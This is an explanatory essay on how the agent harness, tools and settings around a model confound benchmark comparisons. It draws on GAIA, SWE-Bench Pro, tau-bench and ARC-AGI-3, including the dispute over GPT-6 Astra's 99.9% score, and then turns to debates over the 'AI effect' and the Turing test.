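A fairer test runs every model through every harness. Starace did this in June 2026 with GAIA, the benchmark of web research and file-reading questions. His first harness, called ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and acting until it has an answer. In the second, the same model plays three roles: one plans, one acts and one reviews the work. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and a fresh copy of the model carries it out.

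He ran five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each and reasoning mode off. Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness. But about a fifth of Opus's runs in the second and third harnesses crashed, mostly because Anthropic's web tool returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read. The 28-point gap leaves out the crashed runs, which amounts to assuming they would have gone as well as the others. If the crashed runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

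The tools also differed, since ReAct had a web browser while the other two harnesses had web search and a text editor. Opus improved on its ReAct score by about the same amount in both of those harnesses, so almost all of its gap is between harnesses that differed in both tools and structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives clearer evidence of the effect of structure because, with the same tools, it got 86.0% of the harder questions right when it wrote a plan first and 75.2% in the three-role harness. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 6 points.

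In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models on the same 15 shopping tasks under each of the four harnesses that come with tau-bench. GPT-4o succeeded on 66.7% of the tasks under one harness and 40.0% under another, a difference of four tasks. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one harness and came last under another.

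An identical rerun of one combination, Sonnet with the tool-calling harness, scored 86.7%, up from 73.3%, because two tasks that had failed now passed. That change was half as large as the largest harness effect in the study, and none of the differences between the best and worst harnesses was statistically significant.

The choice of harness may still have a real effect. The same harness came last for all three models, which would happen by chance only about one time in 16 if the four harnesses were equally good. But an "up to" figure from a small study is nearly always too large, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest of several noisy scores. Even with four equally good harnesses, that gap would average about twice the standard error of a single score.

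### Three harnesses that hardly mattered

The largest of these experiments seems to contradict the others. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models through three harnesses on all 642 tasks of their repaired SWE-Bench Pro. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved and, in brackets, how many of the 51 hardest it solved.

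| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Dan and colleagues found that the task explained 32% of the variance in pass/fail results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

The harness explained only 0.3% of the variance, but the harnesses' average scores over the three models still ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%. That three-point gap is a small part of the variance because whether a particular run passes depends far more on the task and on luck. The model's 2.7% corresponds to a gap of 8.5 points between the best and worst model. By the same kind of calculation, the harness explained 2.9% of the variance in the tau-bench study and the model 0.8%, with harness averages 22 points apart.

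The harness did have a large effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness, 3.5 to 3.7 million. The typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful one, so the models mostly failed by running too long rather than by stopping early.

### Why the results differ

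Part of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers chose. Inkling is much weaker than the other two models in Dan and colleagues' study, and it accounts for most of the effect of model choice on scores. Without Inkling, models and harnesses would have mattered about equally, since the two remaining models differ by 0.9 points on average and the three harnesses by about 0.8.

The scores were also close to the maximum. A model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most four points from a better harness. The S-shaped curve that links capability to scores can correct for this limit.

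On that scale, Kimi K3's improvement from 96.0% with Pi to 97.7% with OpenCode is worth about 0.57 units of capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained as much on SWE-bench Verified when a more elaborate harness raised its score from 52.8% to 66.4%. Kimi's gain could be partly luck, since it was the only significant difference among six comparisons of the two stronger models. But harness effects are hard to detect on a nearly saturated test. Inkling had more room to improve, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a gap of 22 percentage points.

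### Do stronger models need less help?

Harnesses plausibly matter less as models improve, because a good model can plan its own work and recover from mistakes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found this pattern for fixing bugs. They first compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands, an elaborate harness, beat the simple mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Little of this drop is due to the stronger model having less room to improve its score, because the advantage still fell by more than half when measured in units of capability.

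They then ran their own tests in September 2026, using ten Chinese open-weight models without reasoning mode. On 300 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the ones in the middle, and made little difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without it.

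On larger and more open-ended jobs, the pattern reversed. In ProgramBench, a model gets a working program that it can run but whose code it can't see, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Here OpenCode reliably helped only the newest models. On the full set of 200 programs, it raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5%.

Starace's results fit both patterns. On the easier GAIA questions, with crashed runs left out, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, which are Anthropic's small, medium and large models. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. A harness probably helps most when a task is near the limit of what the model can do. It matters less when the task is so hard that the model fails even with better tools, or so easy that it succeeds without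 them. As models improve, the tasks at the limit get harder, so harness effects may disappear from an old benchmark and reappear on a new one.

### What the harness gives and takes away

The effect also depends on how the harnesses differ. All three in Dan and colleagues' study let the model run commands, and a capable model can read, search and edit files with commands alone. The models got round the 30-second limit in mini-swe-agent by running long jobs in the background. A harness with no way to run code would have made a much bigger difference.

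Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each on ProgramBench. Tools for reading and editing files raised scores by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Specialised helpers, such as one that compares the new program's output with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Automatically shortening the record of earlier work, which cuts costs, lowered scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details that the model needed later.

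One task was to recreate jq, a tool for processing data files. With the simple harness, the agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the new parts added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. The better harness seems to have stopped it from wasting effort on minor details. The researchers picked out this example, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how typical the result was.

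A harness can also do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable database. It has to fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. In the benchmark's original harness, ordinary software did all of this. Seven models, from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5, submitted the same records on a task about duplicates, and every list was perfect.

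The researchers then left those jobs to the models. Claude Fable 5 and three others still got perfect scores, GPT-4o's fell to 40%, and Llama's fell from 100% to zero. Each score came from only five runs on one kind of task, but a change that large is not noise. Llama submitted an empty list in this harness, though it could fetch many of the records in other tests.

GPT-4o's failures came from a page-numbering mistake. It began by requesting page 0, but the database starts at page 1. In a set of 30 runs, it went on to try page 1 in 14 and succeeded every time. In the other 16, it kept requesting page 0 and never got any data. A harness that handled page numbers would have hidden this weakness. That would suit a company that needs the records, but someone testing whether GPT-4o can recover from its own mistakes needs to leave the page numbers to the model.

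### Measuring a gain in training compute

A six-point gain from a harness may mean little on one test and a lot on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such gains, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, to get the same improvement without the better prompt, tool or harness.

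Suppose that, on some test, models gain 8 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A new harness then raises one model from 40% to 46%. Its compute-equivalent gain is:

10^(6/8) ≈ 5.6

On this test, the harness adds six points, as much as multiplying training compute by 5.6 would. On a test where a tenfold increase in training compute adds 16 points, the same six-point gain would match an increase of only about 2.4 times.

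Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for prompting methods, tools, harnesses and other improvements made after the main training. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They were also cheap to develop, since any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These estimates came from other people's results on the models of the time, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The method also needs scores from similar models trained with different amounts of compute, and companies often don't publish how much they used. It leaves out running costs too. A developer pays for extra training once, but a harness that doubles the number of tokens costs more with every use. With Kimi K3, mini-swe-agent used twice as many tokens as Pi.

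## How can a gain be traced to the model rather than to what surrounds it?

When a company releases a new model and a new harness together, a higher score may come from either of them or from the way they work together. A tester can separate these by running both the old and the new model with both the old and the new harness. The four scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Old harness | New harness |
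|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

A headline would probably compare the 20% with the 80% and report a gain of 60 points. The *model effect* is the change in score when only the model changes. Here it is 20 points with the old harness and 50 with the new one. The *harness effect* is the change when only the harness changes, which is 10 points for the old model and 40 for the new one. The *interaction* is the difference between the two harness effects:

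interaction = (80 − 40) − (30 − 20) = 30 points

Subtracting one model effect from the other gives the same figure. If the interaction were zero, the new model would add the same number of points with either harness, and everyone could agree on how to divide the 60 points. With a large interaction, the division depends on the order of comparison, and both orders are arithmetically correct. Someone who swaps the model first credits 20 points to the model and 40 to the harness, while someone who swaps the harness first credits 50 to the model and 10 to the harness.

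Averaging their answers would give 35 points for the model and 25 for the harness. But the average doesn't show that the new model gains four times as much from the new harness as the old model does, so it's better to publish all four scores.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests for AI, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and replies with an action such as pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to work out what counts as winning, and then win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of ten human testers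 could finish on their first try.

A model gets more credit for finishing a level in fewer actions. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the test cuts off any model that goes past that. Extra credit for beating the baseline is capped. Later levels count for more, with the sixth weighted six times as heavily as the first. If a model finishes only the first three levels of a six-level game, using twice the baseline actions on each, it scores about 7% for that game. The overall score is the average across games.

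The foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and another 55 fully private ones for its competition. In March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

### The missing fourth score

In September 2026 OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. News reports compared this with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology news site TNW later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

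The foundation had tested Astra with two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it.

| Semi-private set | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
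|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ? |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the Standard harness, the gain from Sol to Astra is 54.9 points. The widely quoted gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92.1 points, and the other 37.2 points come from changing Astra's harness. (The two Astra scores are its best with each harness, and they used different reasoning efforts. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness effect at equal effort was 35.9 points.)

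Neither ARC Prize's article on Astra nor TNW's gives a score for Sol with the Provider Adapter. The foundation says it will report both harnesses from now on, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is the place to look for it. The missing score could change the division of the 92.1 points completely:

| If Sol scored this with the Provider Adapter | Harness effect for Sol | Model effect with the Provider Adapter | Interaction |
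|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 89.9 points | 35 points |
| 45% | 37.2 points | 54.9 points | 0 |
| 80% | 72.2 points | 19.9 points | −35 points |

In the top row, Sol can't make use of better memory, and almost the whole gain requires the new model. In the bottom row, Sol could already play most of the games well, but the Standard harness was limiting its score. In that case, the 19.9 points might understate how much better Astra is, because it has no room left to improve with the Provider Adapter. For now, we know that Astra did far better than Sol under one set of conditions, but not how much of the 92.1 points comes from the model.

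### Starting again at every move

OpenAI had already investigated why Sol did so badly. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two problems with the official harness at the time.

Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 screens if each grid cell takes one character. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of that level before a model finished it.

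OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

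The scoring formula squares efficiency, so a tripled score does not necessarily mean three times as many solved levels. If Sol had solved exactly the same levels with 41% fewer actions, its score would still have roughly tripled. But Sol did get further in at least one game, finishing all six levels with the new settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

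The experiment kept the model fixed, so the improvement came from the harness. OpenAI reported only the combined gain from the two settings, and showing what each contributed would take two more runs, each with one setting switched on. OpenAI also ran the test itself and sells the interface that provides these settings. But if its explanation is right, better memory should help other models too, and the foundation's later results for Astra support this.

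The 38.3% doesn't fill the gap in the table because it comes from different games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. If the new settings multiplied both scores by the same amount, Sol would get about 22% on the semi-private set. If they added the same number of points to both, it would get about 33%. We have no good reason to prefer either calculation. It is also unclear which set is harder, since *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. OpenAI's set-up may also differ from the Provider Adapter in other ways.

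### A table with all four scores

ARC Prize published a complete table for a different pair of changes, reasoning effort and harness. It tested Astra at six effort levels with both harnesses, so we can compare the two effects on the semi-private set.

| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best of these four scores is 81.1 points higher than the worst. If we raise reasoning effort first, effort adds 45.2 points and the harness adds 35.9. If we change the harness first, the harness adds 80.5 points and effort adds 0.6. Reasoning effort therefore seems extremely important for these games if we look only at the left-hand column, but hardly seems to matter if we look only at the right-hand one.

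OpenAI's account of Sol suggests why. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work everything out again, and it can do this more thoroughly at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps its earlier reasoning, so it needs less new reasoning each turn. The limit of 100% is also part of the reason.

With reasoning switched off and the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

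### Equal conditions or suitable conditions

ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies using the same minimal interface. It originally planned to use no harness for official scores, although the software that showed the model each screen and carried its replies forward was a harness in the sense used here. It argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that a future system with general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific outside help, and that testing with a specially built harness could measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

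It had some evidence for this concern. It hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. The model could therefore read the screen and send valid actions, so the format of the test had not caused its failure. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Although these are only two games, they show that a large gain from a harness on one game may not carry over to another.

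OpenAI wants testers to use the settings that its customers get. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during long tasks, so deleting that reasoning tests them under conditions that are rare in its products. The same interface can therefore handicap one model more than another. When reasoning is deleted, a model that writes detailed notes in its replies will lose less than one that does most of its reasoning outside them.

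The Duke harness is weak evidence against OpenAI's settings, because retained reasoning consists only of what the model itself generated earlier. It contains no hints about the games and works the same way when a customer uses the model to fix software. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, makes a similar distinction. According to the website Noqta, he objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any user of a company's interface can switch on.

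Brett Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, suggests another way to judge outside help, which is to ask whether it extends an ability the model has or substitutes for one it lacks. If a model answers questions well only when it can search a database, for example, the score may mostly measure the database. Retained reasoning looks more like an extension, since the model had to produce the reasoning itself. But a model that forgets everything unless software stores it may lack a kind of memory that matters for general intelligence. ARC Prize has a similar reason for keeping the Standard harness.

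ARC Prize now says that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard scores suit a researcher who wants to know how well models from several companies manage their own notes, while the Provider Adapter scores are more useful to a business that plans to give Astra long jobs through OpenAI's interface. Neither use justifies comparing one model's Standard score with another model's Provider Adapter score. Sol and Astra come from the same company, which offers similar memory features for both, so running both with the Provider Adapter would raise no question of fairness between companies.

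### A near-perfect score from a weaker model

Other companies have since reported very high scores with older models. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, say their harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. Their agent could write and run programs, search a log of the game so far, and plan several moves at a time.

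The post says the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which matches the public set, while the 30.16% is an official score on the semi-private set. The comparison therefore changes the games as well as the harness and tools. The company that sells the harness also did the testing. Even a score of 100% on the public set can mean very little. To show this, the foundation released a program that gets full marks on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, outside developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on public games, and the foundation doesn't normally check them.

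None of this shows that the Strands result is wrong. The company says it has published its code, so other people can rerun it, and the post gives no sign that the agent replayed human moves. If the result holds up, Opus 5 with code, a searchable log and plenty of attempts at planning can play the public games about as well as the baseline testers. But the result doesn't measure how much the harness would help on games its designers could not have seen.

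ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, the research harness that Strands built on. Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting where the guards would walk. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers could not run code.

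### How to run the comparison

Before running a test, a tester should write down whether the claim is about the model or the whole system. "Astra is better than Sol at learning unfamiliar games" is a claim about models, so both must run in the same harness. "OpenAI's best available system is better than it was in July" is a claim about systems, so anything can change between the two, but each must be the best system its developer offered at the time. The 92.1-point gap supports neither claim, because the Standard harness was not the best way to run Sol in July.

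To check whether a gain comes from the model, the tester should rerun the old model with the new harness and the new model with the old one. If only one extra run is possible, the old model with the new harness is usually more informative, because developers tend to build harnesses for their latest model and headlines usually report those two together. The tester also needs an exact copy of the old harness, because a setup can change while keeping its name. ARC Prize said in a social media post, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, that it had changed its default prompt to invite models more clearly to carry notes forward, so two "Standard" scores from different months may reflect different prompts.

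Testers can't separate a closed model's weights from software that its developer runs behind the public interface. ARC Prize gives models no tools but acknowledges that a model might use some on the developer's servers. For closed models, "the model" therefore means whatever the company supplies under that name, including any such software.

Both models should also get the same amount of help. If somebody spends two weeks improving the new model's prompt and leaves the old model's prompt unchanged, the measured model effect will include the benefit of that work. The tester could allow each model the same number of practice games and prompt revisions, then freeze the prompts before the real test. Using the same prompt for both is simpler, but it might suit one model better.

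A model's score can also depend on how much is spent on the run. ARC Prize's policy limits a test run to $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's semi-private runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. If earlier models had to stay within the limit, some of Astra's lead could come from the extra spending. Spending can't explain why Astra did better with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, though, because at maximum effort the Provider Adapter run cost a third less. ARC Prize also found that in games Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. That figure leaves out games Astra solved with only one harness, so it may not describe a typical game.

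The test items should be new to both models. Old items are more likely to be in the newer model's training data, and any advantage this gives will appear as part of the model effect in a table of models and harnesses. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour when reasoning about a puzzle from an earlier version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, although the prompt never mentioned that numbers stood for colours. The model had probably learned this code from training data about the benchmark. ARC Prize also thinks that developers can train a model on so many similar puzzles that it no longer has to adapt to a new one, so it designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones.

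Next, the tester should compare the four scores item by item. A harness that adds 50 points on average could add 50 to every game, or 100 to half of them and nothing to the rest. The Duke harness's results on two games look more like the second pattern, which would suggest that it supplies a strategy that works only for some games. A general improvement in memory should help in most games that take many moves and make little difference in short ones, so the tester can also use the item scores to check whether better memory explains the gain.

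Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a model effect. If each of the four scores has a standard error of *s*, and their errors are independent, then:

standard error of one model effect = √2 × *s*

standard error of the interaction = 2 × *s*

A tester therefore needs twice as many items to measure the interaction as precisely as a single model effect. With 55 games and one run of each, even a fairly large interaction could be partly due to chance. Playing the same 55 games in all four runs helps, as it does when comparing two models.

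Finally, somebody should read the transcripts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports on 160 replays and reasoning traces, which the foundation read to find out how two models had scored below 1%. This analysis prompted OpenAI to read some of Sol's attempts. OpenAI also thought the model looked slow and confused, but noticed that it was working out the game from scratch at every move, which suggested that the harness was the cause. An experiment can then test a cause that transcripts suggest, as OpenAI's did by changing the settings and keeping the model fixed.

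### Giving every model the same preparation

Models tested with the same harness can still differ in what they were trained on. One model may score higher than another on school maths because it is better at maths in general, or because its developer trained it on far more school maths problems.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to even this out by giving every model the same extra training on examples of a task before testing it. With 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks, they trained 1,464 separate versions. Each version went through the examples five times, and they kept it as it was at the stage of training when it did best on a separate set of questions. They then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

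They measured whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, it checks whether two benchmarks agree on which model is better:

τ = share of pairs on which they agree − share on which they disagree

The average τ was 0.51 for the models as released and 0.74 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models before the training and 87% after. For maths benchmarks, the average τ rose from 0.56 to 0.82. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th as released, below a much smaller version of GPT-2 from 2019. After all the models had the same extra training, it ranked 16th. It presumably had most of the knowledge already but did not answer in the way the test required.

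This is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings, at least among smaller models, since all 61 had about 14 billion weights or fewer. However, agreement between benchmarks does not prove that the new rankings are right, because several tests can share the same fault. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where the extra training gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Including them might have made the improvement smaller.

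Train-before-test measures how good a model becomes after practice, while a person opening a chatbot wants to know how good it is now. It also requires at least a thousand or so practice examples and the ability to train the model, which outsiders often don't have for the leading commercial models. It would defeat the purpose of ARC-AGI-3, which tests how a model copes with games that nobody has prepared it for. For a marker such as multiplication, where new examples are easy to generate, a tester could give each model the same training and report scores before and after. If the new model leads only before that training, its developer's choice of training examples probably explains the lead.

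### When the old model is gone

Making all these comparisons requires access to the old model. If its developer has withdrawn it, a tester who saved the old harness can still run the new model in it and measure the effect of changing the model under that harness. But the interaction between model and harness will remain unknown, as it would for Sol if OpenAI withdrew it before anyone ran the missing test.

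The best protection is to run the extra tests while both models are available. Testers should also keep the individual answers, the full settings and the harness code, because later researchers can regrade old answers even if the model is no longer available. Public leaderboards are not a safe substitute for this archive, because ARC Prize says it may remove old models from its list.

Open-weight models stay available longer. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt could still test versions of GPT-2 about six years after OpenAI released it. A tester can choose a few such models, store the weights and the software that runs them, and test them again whenever the harness, the grader or the items change. If a stored model's score rises from 30% to 40%, the model can't be the cause, so something in the test has changed.

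But the tester can't just subtract those ten points from a commercial model's gain, because that would assume the harness helps every model equally. Astra's results at different levels of effort show that such an assumption can be badly wrong even within one model. The reference models should include some that are close in ability to the models of interest. The tester would learn almost nothing about whether the test had become easier from a reference model that scores zero with every harness, as GPT-5.5 nearly did on ARC-AGI-3.

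### When training absorbs the prompt

The boundary between a model and its harness also changes over time. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues got GPT-3 to reason step by step by adding a sentence to its prompt. Two years later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason this way without such a prompt. ARC Prize describes this as a technique moving from outside the model to inside it.

Take GPT-3's results from Kojima's test with simple word problems, and suppose that a later model gets 95% with or without the prompt:

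| | Plain question | Question with "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Later model (invented) | 95% | 95% |

The model effect is 77.3 points with the plain question and 16.3 points with the prompt. The larger figure measures how much the answers improved for people who just type in a question. The smaller one better estimates the growth in capability, because GPT-3 could already solve most of the problems when prompted the right way. Nobody knew this in 2021, so a tester would have reported the larger figure. A new prompting technique can therefore change our estimate of an old model's capability, which is another reason to keep old models running.

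Training can do more than save people from typing a step-by-step prompt. A model can learn to reason more accurately, check its work and abandon a bad approach, none of which a short instruction guarantees. *ARC-AGI-3* credits o1 and its successor o3 with the first real progress by language models on the original ARC puzzles, and reports that models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on them in March 2026. This suggests that the training improved the reasoning itself. A direct test would give the older models the best known step-by-step prompt and measure how much of the difference remains.

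The same thing may now be happening with memory. When Astra played with the Standard harness, it invented a compact shorthand for its notes to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. Some of Astra's 54.9-point lead over Sol may therefore come from writing better notes, which partly make up for the reasoning that the Standard harness deletes. If the next model writes such good notes that it scores 99% with the Standard harness, the official chart will show a jump of about 36 points, but someone who already runs Astra with the Provider Adapter would see almost no improvement on these games.

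## Why do people disagree about what a passed marker means?

Two people can agree on a score, and on the model, settings and harness that produced it, yet one may think the machine did something that takes intelligence while the other thinks the task never took much. The second reaction is common and is known as the *AI effect*. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes it as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and then to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds.

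Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed in *Machines Who Think* that once researchers had solved a problem, people stopped treating the solution as evidence of intelligence, and it became part of some other field. AI researchers were left with only the problems they had not solved. Reading printed text, for example, was once a central problem in AI and is now an ordinary feature of a scanner.

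The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and Douglas Hofstadter reported it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter's version is about how people use the name of a research field, and it can be true without anyone being mistaken. Tesler's is about intelligence, which is what people argue about when a machine passes a marker.

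### Chess before and after 1997

In the late 1940s, Alan Turing was willing to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence. According to Gonçalves, his critics dismissed chess in 1949 because it follows fixed rules, and demanded mastery of language instead. Others thought success at chess would mean much more. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, suggested in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Hofstadter guessed, in the same book as Tesler's remark, that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry.

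IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but it could not talk about poetry or anything else. It examined about 200 million positions a second, which critics called brute force rather than understanding. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

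The people who treated chess as a marker of intelligence were mostly not the people who dismissed it after Deep Blue won in 1997. The critics of 1949 had never accepted chess as a marker, so they had no claim to retract. Hofstadter did change his mind, and he said so openly. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives a better reason for his new view than Deep Blue's reliance on brute force. Deep Blue could do only one thing, and we are unlikely to call something intelligent if it excels in a single domain.

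### Three changes that look alike

People use the phrase "moving the goalposts" for three different things.

Critics sometimes find that a model passed a test by using a shortcut. For example, a model that calls every number prime gets full marks on a test made only of primes. Critics are right to reject that result, but a test that also included composite numbers could still show whether the model can identify primes.

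Sometimes the machine does the task properly, and the critic realises that success never implied the wider ability people had assumed. Deep Blue did play better chess than Kasparov, so the result stands, but people have to change the conclusion they drew from it.

Sometimes a critic raises the standard only because a machine has met it, without having learned anything new about the task or the machine, and only then is the accusation of moving the goalposts fair.

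All three critics will say something like "that doesn't really count", so we need other evidence to tell them apart. We can check what each critic said before the result and whether the new standard would also exclude people. For example, a critic who wrote in advance that a pass wouldn't count if the machine could only play chess has not changed their standard. If a critic now says that real intelligence means composing a great symphony, nearly everyone would fail that standard too.

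The critics of 1949 do well on these questions. They stated their objection almost fifty years in advance, and people can do many things that don't follow fixed rules. Hofstadter had said the opposite beforehand, which counts against him. But he could say what he had learned, and people easily meet the requirement to do more than one thing.

An honest critic can still fail the first question, because nobody can list every possible shortcut beforehand. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* suggests another check, borrowed from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A good excuse for a failed theory makes a new prediction that somebody can test. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small loops to the planets' paths to fit what they saw, but the loops predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, later astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated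 where it should be, and found Neptune there.

The complaint about brute force passes this check. If Deep Blue won mainly by searching, the same method should do badly at Go, a board game with far more possible moves on each turn. That prediction held for almost two decades. The program that first beat a top professional at Go, in 2016, still searched, but it relied on neural networks to choose which moves to consider.

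### The test that Turing's critics asked for

In 1950 Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine does well if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. For decades this *Turing test* was the most famous marker in AI.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

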